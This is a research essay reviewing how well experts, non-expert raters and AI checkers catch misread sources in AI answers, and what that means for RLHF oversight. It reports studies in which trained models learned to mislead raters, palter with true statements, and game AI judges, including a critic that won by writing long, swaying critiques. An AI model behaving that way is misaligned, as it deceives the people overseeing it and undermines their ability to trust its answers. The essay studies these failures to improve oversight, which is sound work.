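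The citation auditor found what appears to be a natural misreading. A paper written by an earlier version of the system described MentorNet, a technique for training on mislabelled data, as selecting the examples with the smallest errors, but MentorNet learns how much weight to give each example. The MentorNet paper's abstract was enough to expose this mistake, but the auditor must label a claim "unverifiable" when it depends on the body of a paper.

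### Forty-five scientists and the AI reviewers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, from May 2026, tests on a much larger scale whether AI systems read papers correctly. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, could open the supplementary files and code as well as the text.

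A criticism counted as correct if it was clear and the problem it described really existed, so an incorrect one was often a misreading of the paper. On average, 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper were correct, compared with 83.7% for Claude and 81.9% for Gemini. The average was 92.3% for each paper's best human reviewer and 79.1% for its worst. The scientists who rated the criticisms also chose the best and worst reviewers, which probably widened the gap between them.

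The AI reviewers did better on other measures. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewer's. A system can therefore give useful criticism and still misread papers more often than a good specialist does.

In 37 comments, the scientists noted that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude wrote that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper devoted an equation and several lines to that correction. Gemini wrote that a brain-imaging paper did not describe its imaging methods, apparently because that part of the text had no heading. In these cases the AI reviewer failed to find a passage, and a second search would probably have fixed the error.

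Misquotation was much rarer. The researchers put five comments in a category for misquoted or invented quotations, but only one clearly describes a misquotation. Gemini misquoted a neuroimaging paper and then criticised the paper for the misquoted claim. Because comments were optional, the counts show which problems the scientists chose to mention and can't be read as error rates.

The same study also tested whether newer models could judge the criticisms in place of the scientists. Two scientists had each rated 908 of them. On whether a criticism was correct, GPT-5.4 agreed with the main rater 82.0% of the time, not far below the second scientist's 85.8%.

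GPT-5.4 was less impressive at catching incorrect criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether 779 of the criticisms were correct, and judged only 36 of those incorrect. GPT-5.4 caught 23 of the 36, or 64% (95% interval about 48% to 78%). It also rejected 41 of the 743 correct criticisms. Its verdict matched the scientists' in 93.1% of the 779 cases, but a judge that accepted everything would have matched in 95.4%. This is the clearest case of a checker scoring high on agreement while missing many of the rare errors.

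In most of its wrong rejections, GPT-5.4 dismissed a whole criticism because something in the paper answered part of it. One human reviewer had asked the authors to state their sample sizes in a consistent place. GPT-5.4 rejected the request because the sample sizes usually appeared in the results section, although the reviewer's complaint was about inconsistency. A checker that makes the opposite mistake, passing a whole claim because the source supports part of it, would miss over-generalisations.

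| Checker | Errors | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation auditor (Nguyen and Bagci) | Planted wrong sources | 5 of 5 in each of three runs | 0 of 6 citations in each run |
| Claim auditor (Nguyen and Bagci) | Planted overclaims | 6 of 6 in each of three runs | 2 of 57 claims over three runs |
| Claim auditor (Nguyen and Bagci) | Natural overclaims | 3 of 5 | 24 of 173 sentences |
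| GPT-5.4 (*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*) | Incorrect criticisms of papers | 23 of 36 | 41 of 743 criticisms |

Detection rates are lower in the two tests on natural errors than in the tests on planted ones. Both samples are small, and none of the four tests used misreadings of sources in AI answers, so the table is only a rough guide to how checkers would perform on such misreadings.

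### When the checker resembles the author

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If two checkers each catch 70 of 100 errors independently, together they miss about nine. If both miss the same 30, the second adds nothing. The same problem arises when one model checks another's answer. A model that takes "is associated with" to mean "lowers" when it writes a summary may do the same when it checks one.

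In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, different AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of comparisons, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. Some of this overlap may come from the study's design, because the AI reviewers all had the same instructions and could each raise at most five points, while the human reviewers had no limit.

Three models acting as judges provide better evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with one another on the significance of a criticism 85% to 89% of the time, but with the scientists 54% to 65% of the time. The scientists agreed with each other 60% of the time. The models also agreed more with one another on whether a criticism was correct, though by a smaller margin. They may apply one standard more consistently than people do, but a second model's approval is still weaker evidence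 than a second expert's would be.

Using a checker from a different company may not avoid shared errors, since the three judges came from three companies and still had a common standard. The judges' agreement with the scientists was also not consistently higher or lower for reviews written by a model from their own family. GPT-5.4's agreement on correctness was higher for GPT-5.2's reviews than for AI reviews in general, while the Claude and Gemini judges' agreement was lower for reviews from their own families.

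None of these studies measured whether a checker is more likely to miss a misreading by a similar model. Researchers could test this by collecting misreadings from several model families, having specialists confirm them, and giving them all to checkers from each family. If checkers missed more of their own family's errors than equally difficult errors from other families, that would be direct evidence of a shared blind spot. If every checker missed the same errors regardless of which model made them, using a checker from a different company would not help.

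### What still takes an expert

The scientists' most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of what was normal in the field. One criticism from Claude was that an ecology paper's models explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The figures were right, but the ecologist who rated the criticism called 36% impressive for that kind of data. One from GPT-5.2 was that a particle physics paper didn't include everything needed to reproduce its analysis. A specialist replied that this information stays within CERN and that journals don't expect authors to release it.

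The meaning of a sentence can also depend on knowledge it doesn't state. A paper on bacterial communities reported that its results collapsed to a "universal" line. GPT-5.2 read this as a claim about communities in general and criticised it as too broad. In response to a similar criticism by Gemini, a scientist explained that "universal" is a physics term for data that fall on a single curve after rescaling. If an AI summary said that the relationship holds in all bacterial communities, a checker would find the word "universal" in the source and might well pass the summary. An expert who knows the term would recognise the misreading.

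Judging adequacy requires an expert for similar reasons. A checker given more of the cited paper still wouldn't catch the impractical migraine doses that the headache specialists noticed, because such doses can come straight from a trial. The checker would have to identify the dose as questionable and search other sources, such as treatment guidelines.

Automated checkers have the advantage when an error takes a long time to find, because experts can miss a misreading if they never open the source. One neuroimaging paper described all its patient data as coming from adults, but GPT-5.2 looked up the autism dataset the paper cited and found participants aged 2 to 64. One of the scientists listed this among the things the other reviewers had not caught. Another was impressed that GPT-5.2 had read a paper's code, which the scientist did not regularly do because it takes so long.

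This suggests having software check every claim and experts review the flagged claims that depend on field knowledge. The experts should also grade a random sample of the claims that passed, because the software won't flag errors it can't detect. They can also list likely mistakes in advance, as physicians did for the HealthBench questions. Nguyen and Bagci's list of untested conditions works the same way, and it too catches only the overstatements that somebody thought to list.

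## What the detection gap means for oversight by non-expert raters

Experts and automated checkers share the work of judging AI answers with raters who have no training in the subject. The case for worrying about these raters rests on three premises:

1. Raters' approval shapes a model during training or certifies it for release.
2. Non-experts miss subtle misreadings more often than visible errors.
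3. Training and selection favour the answers that raters approve.

If all three hold, a developer who relies on non-expert approval will see visible errors fall while subtle misreadings remain or increase.

### Filtering and learning

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are sound, 20 contain a visible error and 20 contain a subtle one. Suppose also that raters reject 90% of the answers with visible errors, 10% of those with subtle errors and none of the sound ones.

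| Type of answer | Written | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 60 |
| Visible error | 20 | 2 |
| Subtle error | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The raters' review was useful because it lowered the share of faulty answers from 40% to 25%. But the share with a subtle error rose slightly, from 20% to 22.5%, because the raters removed so many other answers. Subtle errors went from half of all errors to 90%.

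The errors that experts miss would probably be mostly subtle too. If experts rejected half of the answers with subtle errors and 90% of those with visible ones, 72 answers would remain, 10 with a subtle error and 2 with a visible one. Subtle errors would still make up 83% of the remaining errors, but only 14% of the remaining answers would contain one. The 14% figure is a better measure of the raters' skill.

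Unlike filtering, training can create subtle errors. Suppose it turns 10 of the 20 visible errors into subtle ones and changes nothing else. Raters would then accept 60 sound answers, 1 with a visible error and 27 with a subtle one. A developer who tracked only approval would see it rise from 80% to 88% and record an improvement, although the model had become no more accurate.

### How well the premises hold

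Developers use raters' approval most directly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score or compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. Developers then train the AI model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters overlook misreadings of sources, the reward model can fail to penalise them, including in answers that no person reads.

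Non-expert approval is only one of the signals that developers now use. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the result. For tasks that are harder to verify, developers rely substantially on expert labels and ratings from language models, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) says that feedback from AI judges could become a dominant method for such tasks. But people still help to train and evaluate the AI raters, as *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out. The first premise therefore still holds, but often indirectly, and it is unclear how much current training depends on non-experts.

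The second premise is plausible, but no experiment has measured the gap for misread sources. The example's 90% rejection rate for visible errors may also be too high. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers rated short answers with major errors almost as highly as correct ones. If raters miss visible errors as well, approval is a weak signal in general, and closer attention would fix only part of the problem.

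Raters' approval depends on much more than accuracy. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall scores crowdworkers gave. Refusing to answer lowered scores most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. Overall scores also correlated with how assertive an answer sounded (0.68). Models told to sound unsure received the lowest scores, though they also refused more requests. Training on such scores could favour a confident overstatement over a properly hedged finding, even if some raters noticed the difference.

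Invented citations have become rare in systems that search for sources. This fits the prediction that visible errors will fall, but searching could have caused the decline without any help from raters.

### Can a model learn to write errors that pass?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the learning effect directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, a task-specific one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one that used preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with simple tests of their own.

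Thirty-five freelancers judged the story answers and 10 students judged the programs, without being told which came from before or after training. The freelancers had the story and three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. After training, correctness had barely improved in any of the three setups, but the raters approved more of the answers.

| Setup | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
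|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The approval rates for wrong answers cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first setup, the raters' detection rate fell from 59% to 35% after training. They used the full three minutes per question both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they had not become lazier. Some of the trained model's arguments contained invented statistics, while others used real fragments of the story that seemed to support the wrong answer. Using real fragments this way is close to a subtle misreading, and it is hard to catch even with the text at hand. But Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability, so their study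 can't measure a detection gap.

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems with the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward models had not received the stories at all. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward could reflect only how convincing an argument sounded.

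Fluri and colleagues reran the setup that used the general reward model, this time with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut and withheld the stories as before, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also depend on the older model. They did not rerun the other two setups or repeat the human study.

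Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that withholding the story was realistic because people with limited time can't check a long reference for every answer.

The critique makes the study weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It also suggests that whether RLHF has this effect depends heavily on whether the person or model giving the reward has the source. A rater who doesn't open the cited paper is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the story.

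*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later paper, supports the general concern. In its experiments, RLHF raised the share of a model's answers with the top evaluator rating to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words also rose by about 9.8%, unverified claims by 4.2%, and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1%. The increase in paltering is the most relevant here because a misleading but true statement can survive a check against its source.

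Kenton and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, though their judge was an AI model. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as the reward. The judge's scores kept rising while the trained model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge received the whole question and the written solution, so missing text can't explain the result.

Filtering follows from simple arithmetic wherever there is a detection gap. Experiments with AI judges provide good support for learning, but the main experiment with human raters is in doubt.

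### Sources, rubrics and test items

The simplest remedy is to give raters the source, but they need it in a form they can use. Wen's raters had the whole story and still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers about it. Selected evidence worked better for Jain and colleagues, who asked crowdworkers to rate the accuracy of sentences from Gemini's answers. On the 280 sentences where an AI checker had low confidence, raters were 69.3% accurate without help and 73.3% accurate when they saw search results and short, word-for-word quotes from web pages. But a short quote can omit the same limit that a misreading ignores, so raters also need easy access to the surrounding text.

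Specialists can put their knowledge into a rubric once, and non-experts can then apply it many times. Elasky and colleagues note that developers often bring experts back into training by having them design rubrics. No study seems to have measured how much a rubric improves non-experts' detection of subtle misreadings. The best evidence comes from the audit of AI Overviews, in which an AI grader given physicians' specific warnings caught errors that it missed with a general instruction. In the filter example, a rubric that raised the rejection rate for subtle errors from 10% to 40% would leave 12 of them instead of 18. The rubric would work only for misreadings that the specialists had expected.

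Developers can also mix answers with known errors into raters' ordinary work. Hosking and colleagues ran an easy version of this check with responses written for a different request. Crowdworkers scored these lower than the matching responses over 97% of the time, yet still underreported factual errors. Attentive raters can therefore pass an easy test and still miss the errors that matter.

Specialists need to write or confirm realistic test items, and each rater needs to see many of them. If a rater catches 3 of 10 planted misreadings, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If they catch 30 of 100, it runs from about 21% to 40%.

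### Where expert time does most good

Experts can't check everything, so developers might send them only the claims most likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues tested a version of this with crowdworkers instead of experts. Their AI checker rated each of 1,918 sentences up to 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of ratings that matched the most common one.

The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowd's majority vote. Using the crowd's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving evidence to the crowd raised it further, to 91.3%.

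Experts might do better than the crowd, but they would see only the 280 sentences the checker doubted, not the misreadings it had confidently accepted. About 125 of the checker's 236 errors were in sentences it had rated with high confidence, so even if experts judged every doubtful sentence perfectly, overall accuracy would reach only about 93.5%.

Confidence therefore shouldn't be the only basis for using experts' time. The benefit also depends on how much harm an error would do and how much better the expert is at catching it:

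benefit of expert review = chance of error × harm × (expert detection rate − non-expert detection rate)

Suppose an AI answer makes two claims about a drug trial, and raters check both against the source. The first claim gives an exact figure and has a 10% chance of being wrong. Non-experts would catch 80% of such errors and experts 90%. The second claim applies the trial's result to a new group of patients and has a 5% chance of being wrong. Non-experts would catch only 20% of these errors and experts 60%. Using an expert instead of a non-expert would raise the chance of catching an error by 1 percentage point for the first claim (0.10 × 0.10) and 2 points for the second (0.05 × 0.40). If both errors would do equal harm, expert review is twice as useful for the second claim, even though that claim is half as likely to be wrong.

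Nobody has measured these rates for different kinds of claim, so developers would have to estimate them. They could reasonably start with claims about causes, doses or which patients a result applies to.

Random checks of accepted claims need large samples to show that errors are rare. If an expert who misses nothing finds no errors in 20 accepted claims, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 claims without an error.

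### Sandwiching and AI-assisted rating

AI help might let non-experts do some of the experts' work. Researchers can test this with sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task that a model can do better than typical non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the model to do the task as well as they can without help from the experts, who only score the result. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both good and discredited research.

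Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified oversight experiment. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts to score the results. Participants with a chatbot's help did better than either they or the chatbot did alone. On exam questions, the help closed about 55% of the gap between unaided participants' scores and experts' estimated scores. On questions about long stories, with a five-minute limit, it closed about 63%.

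Real oversight would be harder than the study, where participants saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which strategies worked. The researchers also excluded two of the ten participants because they did so well without help. When participants' combined answers to the exam questions had the highest possible confidence, only 81% were right.

A reanalysis of the same data makes the result less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have achieved part of the gain simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the chatbot's when they didn't. That strategy will stop helping once models know everything the participants know.

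Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people and questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They chose the questions so that the model's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants who could question a chatbot got 71% right, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's answer. In a second study, 106 freelancers read an AI's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They got only 73% to 74% right, against 75% for the AI, and their research made them more confident in its answers even when those were wrong. Both studies used models that are now old.

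| Study and task | Non-experts alone | Model alone | Non-experts with AI help | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 90.0% (estimate) |
| Bowman and colleagues, story questions | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 93.5% (no time limit) |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 55% | 75% | 71% | Not tested |
| Jain and colleagues, 280 doubtful sentences | 69.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% | Not tested |

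Aided participants did better than the model in three of the four rows. In the last row, though, the researchers had selected sentences the model was unsure about. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software development, with experts judging how closely the result matches what a non-expert user wanted. None of these studies tested misread papers.

Whether AI help improves raters' judgments or misleads them depends heavily on its form. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. Jain and colleagues showed crowdworkers an AI checker's reasoning and verdicts. Where the checker was right, this raised their accuracy from 71.3% to between 84% and 86%, but where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than without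 help. Showing them only search results and quotes raised accuracy to 79.3% where the checker was right and did not lower it where the checker was wrong.

Even the evidence stopped helping once crowdworkers had more practice. In a later round, the unaided crowdworkers' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing all of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores now made crowdworkers less accurate.

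In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to an AI adviser that argued for an assigned position. In the 140 sessions where a person started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the person kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. The adviser had real sources to cite, so some of its arguments may have resembled misreadings of them, but the study did not classify the arguments.

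### Debate between models

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors. If one misreads a source, for example, the other could quote the sentence that limits the finding.

In the COVID-19 study, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single adviser. This comparison is biased towards debate because the researchers assigned the single adviser to the wrong side about half the time, and a real assistant would usually be wrong less often.

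Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no gain. Accuracy started low because, by design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, they did only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

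Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems, using one model to propose an answer and another to criticise it. In three pairs, criticism made the judge 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. Criticism helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and rebuttals added little.

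If this holds for human raters, one short critique with a quote from the source could be an easy way to expose a misreading, provided the rater looks up the quote. But in the most relevant test so far, Jain and colleagues showed crowdworkers two AI arguments about each doubtful sentence, one that it was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. The arguments did not improve the crowdworkers' accuracy over no help, and they worked significantly worse than search results and quotes alone.

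Debate may be more useful during training. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics training, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% with the judge alone, and did not fall afterwards. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques that swayed the judge. Such a limit could be a problem for subtle misreadings, since explaining why a trial's design doesn't support a claim can take more than 150 words.

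### Objections

Non-expert raters may need only the source to catch many misreadings, as the planted-error questions in the *greCAPTCHA* study suggest. If most misreadings are like this, the second premise is true mainly of raters who don't check the source, and developers could solve much of the problem by paying for more time and supplying the relevant passages. The argument would still apply to raters who have three minutes per answer, and to misreadings that look right to a non-expert even when compared with the source, such as taking the physics term "universal" to mean "in all cases".

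Models may also become better checkers than experts, and they already beat crowdworkers at some fact-checking. If developers stopped using non-expert raters, the first premise would no longer hold as stated. But the same problem can arise with an AI judge, as it did in the mathematics training. And if developers use crowdworkers' labels to decide whether a checker is good enough, it could score well by missing the same errors that crowdworkers miss.

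A third objection is that expert labels are also fallible and can be close to arbitrary on some questions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined experts' ratings of AI answers about mental health. The intraclass correlation for how well answers handled boundaries was 0.087, so only about 9% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the answers. Experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Averaging such ratings can produce a label that no expert would endorse.

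Experts should find it easier to agree on misread sources, because they can compare each claim with a fixed text. The argument requires only that experts catch these errors more often than non-experts do. Suppose the experts in the filter example reject half of the answers with subtle errors but wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones. They would accept 57 sound answers and 10 with subtle errors, compared with 60 and 18 for the non-experts. Removing eight more flawed answers is worth losing three sound ones and paying for the experts' time only if the errors would do enough harm.
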